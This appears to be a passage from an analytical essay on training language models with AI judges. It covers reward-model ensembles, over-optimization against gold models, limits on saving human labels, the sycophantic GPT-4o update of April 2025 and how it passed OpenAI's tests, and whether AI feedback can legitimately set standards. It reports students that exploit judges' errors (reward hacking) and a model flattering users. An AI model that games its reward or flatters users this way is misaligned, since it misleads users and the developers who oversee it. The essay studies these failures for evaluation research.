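Xu and colleagues extended the idea by presenting the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one, which let them measure the judge's preference for elaboration. This worked because they had decided that the extra words added nothing of value. For traits such as bluntness or warmth, people may disagree about whether the two versions are equally good.

**Ensembles.** Averaging several reward models reduces each model's own errors but not the errors they share, as with a team of human labelers. The models' disagreement reflects only their own errors. If these are independent and equally variable, then for J judges

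average disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

If each of ten judges has an individual error with variance 1, their disagreement is 0.9 whether the error they share has variance 0 or 1. But the variance of their average's error is 0.1 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so a developer who measured only disagreement could not tell the two cases apart. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for training: as an ensemble grows, the student's true performance approaches that of a student trained on the judges' average opinion, including any bias they share.

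*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Models with separate pre-training made a better ensemble than models that differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a student trained on an ensemble's scores at first got better at school math problems, but later its accuracy fell while the ensemble's scores kept rising. The researchers could see the fall only because the problems had known answers.

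Even so, ensembles are worth having. Afrin and Shihab had single judges and panels of up to five choose among as many as 32 answers to a math problem. The five-judge panel overrated its chosen answers much less than single judges did, and chose correct answers slightly more often. More elaborate ways of combining the judges chose correct answers no more often than a plain average did. However, the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for any method to do well.

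**Distance from the starting model.** The KL divergence between a student and its starting model measures how much the student has changed, but not whether the change was good. A large divergence is a reason to look more closely, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from reward errors can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. A small divergence is only partly reassuring, because a student identical to its starting model has a divergence of zero and keeps all of that model's biases.

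There is also no known distance at which trouble begins. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges and a larger, fixed one as the reference. They tried five penalty strengths. The student moved furthest under the weakest penalty, and it also earned the highest rating from the reference judge (1,122, compared with 357 under the strongest penalty, in the runs with recorded distances).

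Counting repeated text can reveal a loss of variety that scores miss. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories at the student's highest-rated point began with the same line. This happened despite a consistency check that compared each pair of stories in both orders during training and discarded contradictory verdicts. Variety is still a poor measure of drift in general, because identical answers to a sum are harmless and a model's output can state the same falsehood in many different ways.

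Scoring every word in a reward model's vocabulary can reveal preferences that nobody thought to test. Christian and colleagues checked a version of this method by fine-tuning a Gemma model to favor ten words associated with authority, then comparing it with the original. Their measure identified these words better than the alternatives they tried. When real reward models ranked words as the best thing, those based on Llama placed words about authority and fairness higher than those based on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

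The rankings turn a hidden preference into a list of words that a person outside the loop can read and object to, though they don't show whose values are right.

A developer can archive a judge and later have it label the same pairs as its successor. If the two disagree more often than two runs of the same judge would, the standard has changed. The comparison can't show whether it moved toward or away from what people value, and it misses any error that was there from the beginning. In the example of two equally good writing styles, a judge that has always picked style A 55% of the time would match its archived copy.

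Judges also become outdated, a problem that *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines for judges trained specifically to grade. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which newer models correct some of an old judge's mistakes without adding any of their own. If the judge gets 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 94% of the questions, while a model that is right 95% of the time agrees on only 89%. The judge therefore ranks the better model lower, and that model's improvement looks like drift.

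### Over-optimization and the "gold" model

Over-optimization happens when training raises a score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The standard way to study it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes and extends their work. A large, fixed "gold" reward model stands in for people, and the student trains against a "proxy" reward model that learned from the gold model's labels. The student's gold score first rises with the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point, then falls as it moves further away. Wolf and colleagues used the same setup in their retraining experiment.

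Aouad and colleagues asked how far a student can safely move given the amount of preference data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The mathematics resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement takes many more draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. K should grow in step with log M. If K is smaller, the developer gives up some improvement, and if it is larger, the student starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

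In a test of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were then trained on those labels. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score. But M is the number of labels from the gold model, so if that model has a bias, increasing M makes the proxy reproduce the bias more accurately.

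Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as their gold judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs not used in training. It then labeled the training data for smaller judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others gave only a verdict.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, students trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher gold rating. In a separate comparison, a student trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. An earlier version of the reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed set, also trained a better student than a later version with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on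 a fixed test is therefore another internal check that can mislead, because the student soon writes stories unlike the ones in the test.

This conclusion depends on the gold judge, which also gives only a verdict and comes from the same model family as the smaller judges. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict-only judges may share its biases, so the higher ratings of those judges' students could partly reflect these biases rather than better writing. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, the students of verdict-only judges won 42, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. No people compared the stories.

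A gold model can label any number of answers, so researchers can measure precisely how a copy of a standard fails when a student exploits it. But the experiment doesn't measure how the gold model differs from people. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes retraining reward models on updated human feedback as a way to slow over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but with feedback from a gold model.

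### What 400 human comparisons buy

A small independent sample can do what the internal checks can't. Say a judge reports that a new model beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, while people would prefer it in only 55%. With 400 human comparisons, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

so the five-point gap is about two standard errors. That is borderline evidence. The usual test would detect such a gap only about half the time, which is why the earlier examples called for about 800 comparisons.

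A million verdicts from the judge would have a standard error of only 0.05 points, but they would still center on 60%, which is off by five points. Even 100 human comparisons, with a standard error of five points, would be about as accurate as an unlimited number of this judge's verdicts.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't rule out bias in a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can still overstate a model's score by ten percentage points if all its mistakes favor that model.

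Human and judge labels are more useful together. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large random sample and people label a small part of it. The developer subtracts the judge's average from the human average on that shared part, then adds the difference to the judge's overall result. For example, if the judge's result is 60% overall and 61% on the shared part, where the human result is 55%, the corrected estimate is 54%. This removes the judge's average bias even if its cause is unknown.

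For pass-or-fail checks, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to estimate how often a judge catches failures and how often it wrongly flags good answers. If a judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of good answers, it will flag 14% of the answers from a model whose true failure rate is 5%. A developer who knows both of the judge's rates can calculate the true 5% from the observed 14%.

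A correction also needs updating. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because the judge's errors may differ from model to model. In a training loop, the answers change every generation, so a correction measured on one generation may not fit the next.

Very few labels are sometimes enough when they are used only to decide whether to apply a correction. Correcting for elaboration, for example, improves a ranking when elaborate answers are no better than plain ones, but makes it worse when they usually are better. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applies the correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more labels, the rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 decisions, though they estimate that the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

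Using a stronger model as the reference in place of people brings back the original problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in the reference cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but independence is hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab scored the same answers with two models from different families, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which had no answer key. The negative correlation means that one model tended to give higher scores to the answers that the other scored lower.

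### Why a judge saves so few human labels

If human labels can correct a judge, a developer might hope to need only a handful of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. They consider a developer who wants an unbiased estimate of how often a model succeeds, using a random sample of true labels and any number of the judge's verdicts. The judge can make each true label worth at most

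1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model succeeds. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge misjudges 100 of the 1,000 answers, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so people still have to check many of its verdicts to find out how far to trust it. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also flags 100 correct ones, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44, and 400 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 720 human labels alone. If it misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 correct ones,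 ρ² is 0.20, and the 400 labels are only as informative as about 500.

In a successful loop, each new model is meant to surpass the one that judged it. A developer who uses a model's predecessor as its judge is therefore likely to face this limit.

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it often is when a judge can run code, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. Selecting answers to label by a better method than random sampling might also help somewhat. The condition behind the limit also often fails for comparisons between two good models, because if each wins about half the time, a judge can easily agree with people more often than the model wins. The general formula still holds. If the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, ρ is twice its agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time then nearly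 doubles the value of the human labels, while one that agrees two-thirds of the time, about the rate for UltraFeedback's reward model, increases it by only an eighth.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with expert verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how capable the judge is relative to the model it judges.

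### How GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed its tests

Several checks can agree for the same bad reason, as they did for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed test sets, checked its safety, had in-house experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The fixed tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version.

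The A/B test was not independent of the training, although these results looked like separate confirmations. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. Users who enjoyed flattery and agreement in the moment would raise both the reward and the test results. This flaw arose even though the ratings came from people rather than a model.

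Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their worries were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks didn't test for it. The company gave more weight to good metrics than to the vague unease of a few people, which it later called the wrong decision.

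The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, before withdrawing the update, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. Because these were commitments, neither account could show whether they worked.

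The experts were useful because they judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave and their own sense of a good conversation, rather than against what users had clicked on. Still, this is a single case that became known because it went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such a warning is. OpenAI could have measured the problem by having people label whether the model went along with users' false beliefs in a few hundred conversations, but someone would first have had to suspect sycophancy.

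## Whether AI feedback can legitimately improve on human judgment

Human judgment can keep a training loop from drifting, but people sometimes judge badly. Users who tried GPT-4o's April 2025 update liked it, but OpenAI soon withdrew it for being sycophantic. A model judge that penalized flattery would have served those users better than their own ratings did. If AI feedback could routinely make such corrections, developers would have good reason to prefer it to human feedback.

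People who favor AI feedback may be claiming that it is more consistent than human feedback, that it is more accurate by a standard people already accept, or that a model is entitled to set the standard itself. In comparing the two answers about a skin rash, a consistent judge picks the same answer every time, an accurate judge picks the answer that a biopsy would support, and a judge that sets the standard decides whether a frightened patient should hear the odds first or some comfort. Repeating the comparison can show that a judge is consistent, and biopsies can show that it is accurate, but neither gives it authority over how doctors should talk to patients.

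### Where models can judge better than people

Human raters get tired, and they disagree with one another, as the students who checked GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback often did. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) criticize current ways of giving AI moral judgment but grant that a machine could be much more even-handed than people. Whether someone gets a traffic ticket or a new kidney can depend on which person decides.

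*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, repeats a common description of human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and of AI feedback as the opposite. Suppose that people's scores for an answer are right on average but typically off by 1 point, while a model's scores are always 0.2 points too high and otherwise off by only 0.3. The expected squared error of an average of n independent scores is then

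people: 1/n
model: 0.04 + 0.09/n

The model's average is more accurate than the people's average for up to 22 scores, and less accurate beyond that. An answer usually gets only one or two labels, so labels from the model are more accurate for any single answer. But a reward model learns from thousands of similar answers, which averages out much of the noise in human labels without removing the labeling model's bias.

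Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as an attempt to control that bias with written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt that invites harm, criticizes its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these picks. The model judge only applied principles that people had chosen, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

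Early comparisons found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. In a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, people had no statistically significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue, but they rated the AI-feedback models as more harmless. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 53% win rate for AI feedback on summaries and credits the consistency of model labelers. That rate is close to a tie, so it only weakly supports the explanation. These studies also used human ratings to measure success. AI feedback can match raters' tastes with less noise, but if the AI judge notices a flaw that the raters miss, this counts against AI feedback in the comparison.

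Model-written critiques avoid that problem because they point to something a person can check without having to trust the model. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested models that critique computer code. Reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but teams of people and models made fewer false reports than the models alone and caught about as many real bugs.

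Hossain and colleagues found that the best recent AI judges are right more than nine times in ten on comparisons with an agreed answer. But developers have also extended AI feedback to tasks with no agreed answer. Lambert describes a progression from preference labels to rubric-based rewards for work that software can't check. There is much less evidence that AI feedback is accurate on such work.

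### When people prefer AI moral advice

Some recent results concern moral questions, which have no answer key. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. GPT-4 answered the same letters after seeing one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. Participants who didn't know the source rated the two sets of advice as about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

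Online participants showed the clearest preference for GPT-4's advice, choosing it 59.6% of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5% of the time, but neither result was distinguishable from chance. Only 11 of the experts on the panel made direct choices.

A second experiment, with 642 people, measured how attitudes changed when people read the advice. Before seeing any advice, people said they would prefer a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice with the sources labeled chose the human's 53.2% of the time, and those who read them without labels chose it 46.3% of the time.

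Other studies found similar results. In a study by Dillion and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas above Appiah's on almost every measure. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' advice on everyday well-being above the top-voted advice on Reddit. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give advice that people rate more highly.

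Financial advice is a counterexample. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 dimensions. They also rated the AI advice 0.3 standard deviations more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money.

### Quality or persuasion?

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through broad training. A cultural average would please many readers whether or not it was wise. Training could amplify even a modest preference for such advice. If a developer used the 57% as preference labels, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gave both kinds of advice equally often, the ideal student would give GPT-4's kind 94% of the time.

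Style is another possible explanation. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates without knowing which was which. GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher, but a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate, though one example may not have been enough to make the two equally warm or confident.

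Direct tests of persuasion give more reason for doubt. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) varied the reasons a model gave for its moral recommendations. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another of their studies, neither the model's past performance nor how trustworthy people found it affected its influence. People seem to have considered only whether each piece of advice looked good enough.

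Highly rated advisers don't always have more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so their high ratings probably reflected real merits and not just charm.

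These studies leave open how much of the preference for AI moral advice reflects the quality of the advice. Researchers could test this by having the same model write equally polished advice for the opposite course of action. If raters liked both versions equally, their ratings would mostly measure the writing. Following up with people who took the advice would help too, though they might have trouble telling whether the alternative would have turned out better.

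### Epistemic circularity

When human ratings are in doubt, a developer may be tempted to use the judge's own record as evidence that it is reliable. In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) call an argument for the reliability of a source of belief epistemically circular when someone's justification for at least one premise depends on that same source. This circularity concerns reasons, whereas circular training concerns causes. Anyone who trusts a judge only because it approves of its own past verdicts is therefore reasoning in a circle, even if the judge is frozen and comes from outside the training process.

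The philosopher William Alston used sense perception as his main example. Someone could list many things they had seen, note that each was really there, and conclude that their eyes are reliable. But they would need their eyes to confirm that each thing was there. The premises don't include the conclusion, so this is not an ordinary circular argument, and Alston thought it could justify its conclusion if the eyes were reliable. But he worried that a believer in crystal balls could argue the same way. The argument therefore can't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

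Jonathan Vogel's example resembles the case of a model judge more closely. Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but doesn't know it is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes the gauge's reading and, trusting it, also notes that the tank is that full. After many perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that theories on which any reliable process gives knowledge would count her conclusion as knowledge, although almost everyone feels that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

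Stewart Cohen described the problem as knowledge that comes too easily. He considered a rule that a source can give someone knowledge only if they know the source is reliable. To block Roxanne's reasoning, the rule must require them to know this first, independently of the source. But if every source must meet this requirement, none can be the first to provide knowledge, which leads to skepticism.

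One way to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's test is that she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Checking a source against itself can reveal random errors, which often produce contradictions, but not systematic errors, which produce consistent results. Consistency tests on a model judge have the same limit.

Roxanne could settle the matter by dipping a stick into the tank, but Schuster and Kilov argue that moral judgment allows no such independent check. Testers can confirm that a face-recognition system identifies blurred faces because they know who is in each picture. A hard moral case may resemble a blurred picture of a familiar face, which good training would cover, or a picture of a stranger, and nobody has an independent way to tell which.

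Collecting more opinions doesn't correct a mistake that people share. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, because their culture has taught them a mistake, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

### Two judges with opposed values

Suppose one judge values frankness and another values comfort. Each prefers its own kind of answer 90% of the time, and the starting model writes both kinds equally often. After one round of ideal reward training with β at 1, each judge's student writes the kind of answer that judge prefers 90% of the time. Each judge then compares both students with the starting model.

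| Win rate over the starting model | Frank judge's student | Comforting judge's student |
|---|---|---|
| According to the frank judge | 66% | 34% |
| According to the comforting judge | 34% | 66% |

Each judge finds that its own student improved and the other's got worse. In terms of probability,

new odds that the judge's values are right = old odds × P(reports improvement, if right) / P(reports improvement, if wrong)

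Both judges were certain to report improvement if training worked, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The reports usefully show that each student learned what its judge rewards, but they do not show which student a grieving person would be better off talking to.

Two people with the same tastes would produce the same table, so the argument also applies to people who offer their own approval as proof of their good judgment.

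### Three replies

One reply is that human judgment has the same problem. People can't show that their senses, memory or reasoning are reliable without using them. As Lynch and Silva put it, following Alston, we must always take something for granted. If some circularity is unavoidable, it seems unfair to fault a model for it.

This is a good answer to someone who demands proof that every source is reliable, but it is less useful to a developer choosing a judge. Alston at one time defended trust in perception partly because people would find it extremely hard to abandon, whereas a developer can easily replace a model judge. People can also check a model in ways that don't rely on it. And a model's favorable assessment of its own judgments can't remove a specific reason to doubt them, just as someone who suspects a fault in their color vision can't dismiss the suspicion by looking at more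 colors. Many model judges have well-documented faults that give developers such reasons.

Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is one way standards can improve without a final authority outside them. A person compares their general principles with their judgments about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit. An AI judge might rate padding as worthless in general but keep choosing padded answers, and it could find and fix that conflict by itself.

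However, the method works by removing conflicts within a judge's views, and the frank and comforting judges may have none. Each could reach an equilibrium and still disagree with the other. Comparing a person's judgments about cases with a principle is worthwhile because those judgments can conflict with a bad principle. But a developer can train a model until its judgments about cases match the principle, and their agreement would then be evidence of thorough training rather than of a good principle.

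The third reply appeals to what people would accept if they understood more. Ideal observer theories, which Roderick Firth developed in 1952, hold that what is right depends on how a fully informed and impartial person would react. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. On this view, AI feedback can override a rater's verdict and still serve the rater's own standard. A rater who chose the confident answer about the rash, for example, would probably change their mind on learning it was false.

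This seems to be the best defense of AI feedback when a factual mistake explains the human verdict. It is weaker elsewhere, because someone has to predict what better-informed people would think, and a model judge may substitute its own values as easily as a developer may. Better-informed people might also still disagree about frankness and comfort.

A developer could use actual people in place of ideal ones by explaining the judge's verdict to raters and asking whether they now accept it. But given the results of Landes and colleagues, agreement alone would be weak evidence of better judgment. The developer would also need to show other raters an equally skillful case for the opposite verdict. If each group accepted the verdict it had read a case for, the explanations would have persuaded people without improving their judgment. Even a sound result would leave open which preferences should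 count once a model has influenced them.

### Claude's constitution as a practical answer

Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines parts of all these ideas. People wrote principles that they hope others can accept, and a model applies them. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the first version, a list of standalone principles, as a static collection of authoritative sources that researchers used to direct an AI judge. The January 2026 version is written to Claude and gives an argument for every value in it.

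*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they fit unusual cases badly and may teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

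Relying on judgment also gives the model more influence over the standard. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, says that constitutions matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions. A grader has fairly little to interpret in a ban on helping with bioweapons, but a great deal in a request to consider a user's long-term flourishing, which both the frank judge and the comforting judge could sincerely claim to follow. When Claude ranks two answers under that principle, its interpretation determines which one is labeled better.

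Askell and colleagues say that Claude models, besides commenting on the constitution, also wrote first-draft text for it in many cases. A preference that an earlier Claude model expressed in a draft could remain after human editing and help train a later model.

In the closing pages of Claude's constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the core values. Anthropic thinks this would be good for Claude, and that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle. It also wants to hear about disagreement, so it asks current models for feedback and would like to develop more formal mechanisms over time. If Claude didn't want to work for Anthropic, or to help in the ways intended, Anthropic might change its approach, though it would weigh this against other considerations, including commercial strategy.

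Askell and colleagues therefore seek Claude's endorsement and advice, but do not give it a veto. They do not want its safety to be "contingent on Claude accepting this reasoning". They ask it not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident that it is right, because training may have given it flawed values that it can't detect. They say they are uncomfortable asking Claude to act in ways its ethics might ultimately reject, and list this as an open problem.

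Anthropic is right not to rest safety on Claude's agreement with its constitution, because that would be epistemically circular. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, so Claude's approval may show only that the training worked. A model trained on a document with opposite values would probably approve of that document too. Disagreement is more informative because it survived training that pushed the other way. It could still come from a flaw in the model, but people can assess Claude's reasons on their merits.

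The constitution does less to establish who may choose the standard. Anthropic consulted outside experts and published the text, which, as Carlsmith notes, lets the public tell intended from unintended behavior and respond. But the ability to comment doesn't give the public a share in the decision. Schuster and Kilov argue that people have good reason to accept a contested moral verdict if it is probably correct or if a fair political procedure produced it. They conclude that constitutional AI currently offers neither reason.

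### Conditions for legitimacy

A developer who uses a model to make labels more consistent needs little permission, and one who uses it to catch factual errors mainly needs a way to confirm them. Developers need much more than this when the model's judgments determine what counts as a good answer.

People should at least be able to read the standard and find it acceptable. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes testing whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept the constitution, even if some members did not endorse it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) would add rules for how a model forms beliefs, such as how it weighs evidence and when the source of a claim matters. But people may accept a sentence about compassion and reject how the judge interprets it. A developer could have the judge abstain where reasonable people disagree, but the student would then tend to keep any leaning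 its base model had.

Acceptance of general principles therefore needs to come with a way to contest particular verdicts. The people affected would see the reasons for a verdict and could appeal to someone with the power to overturn it. Schuster and Kilov object to training on crowdsourced moral judgments partly because participants can't deliberate about a rule that no one can state in advance. Publishing verdicts and reasons would help with this. But users who have come to enjoy flattery won't complain about it, and others may drop a fair complaint after reading a fluent explanation. So reviewers would have to examine a random sample of verdicts as well as the contested ones, and hear the best case against each.

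Independent checks on an AI judge are hard to arrange. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), from Google researchers, calls for AI systems whose claims others can test, records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. The usual objection is that if a model judges better than people do, human checks will pull it back to their level. This is a real risk when the disagreement is about a fact, and the remedy is to investigate the fact. When no fact would settle the disagreement, as with a choice between a frank eulogy and a gentle one, people who raise the objection are assuming that the model's taste is better, which is the point in dispute. Many disagreements involve both fact and taste, so someone, preferably not the model being checked, would first have to separate the two.

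Being able to reverse a change would limit the damage if a new standard turned out to be wrong. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of models it has deployed or used significantly for as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them. It made this promise partly out of concern for the models' welfare, but it could also use old weights to compare judges from different years or return to an earlier one. However, a developer can only reverse a change that somebody notices, and OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it traced the goblins to their source. Restoring an old model also wouldn't undo changes in the opinions of people who had spent a year talking to its replacement. Releasing a new standard to some users first would keep a comparison group available, but everyone else would have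 to wait for any improvement.
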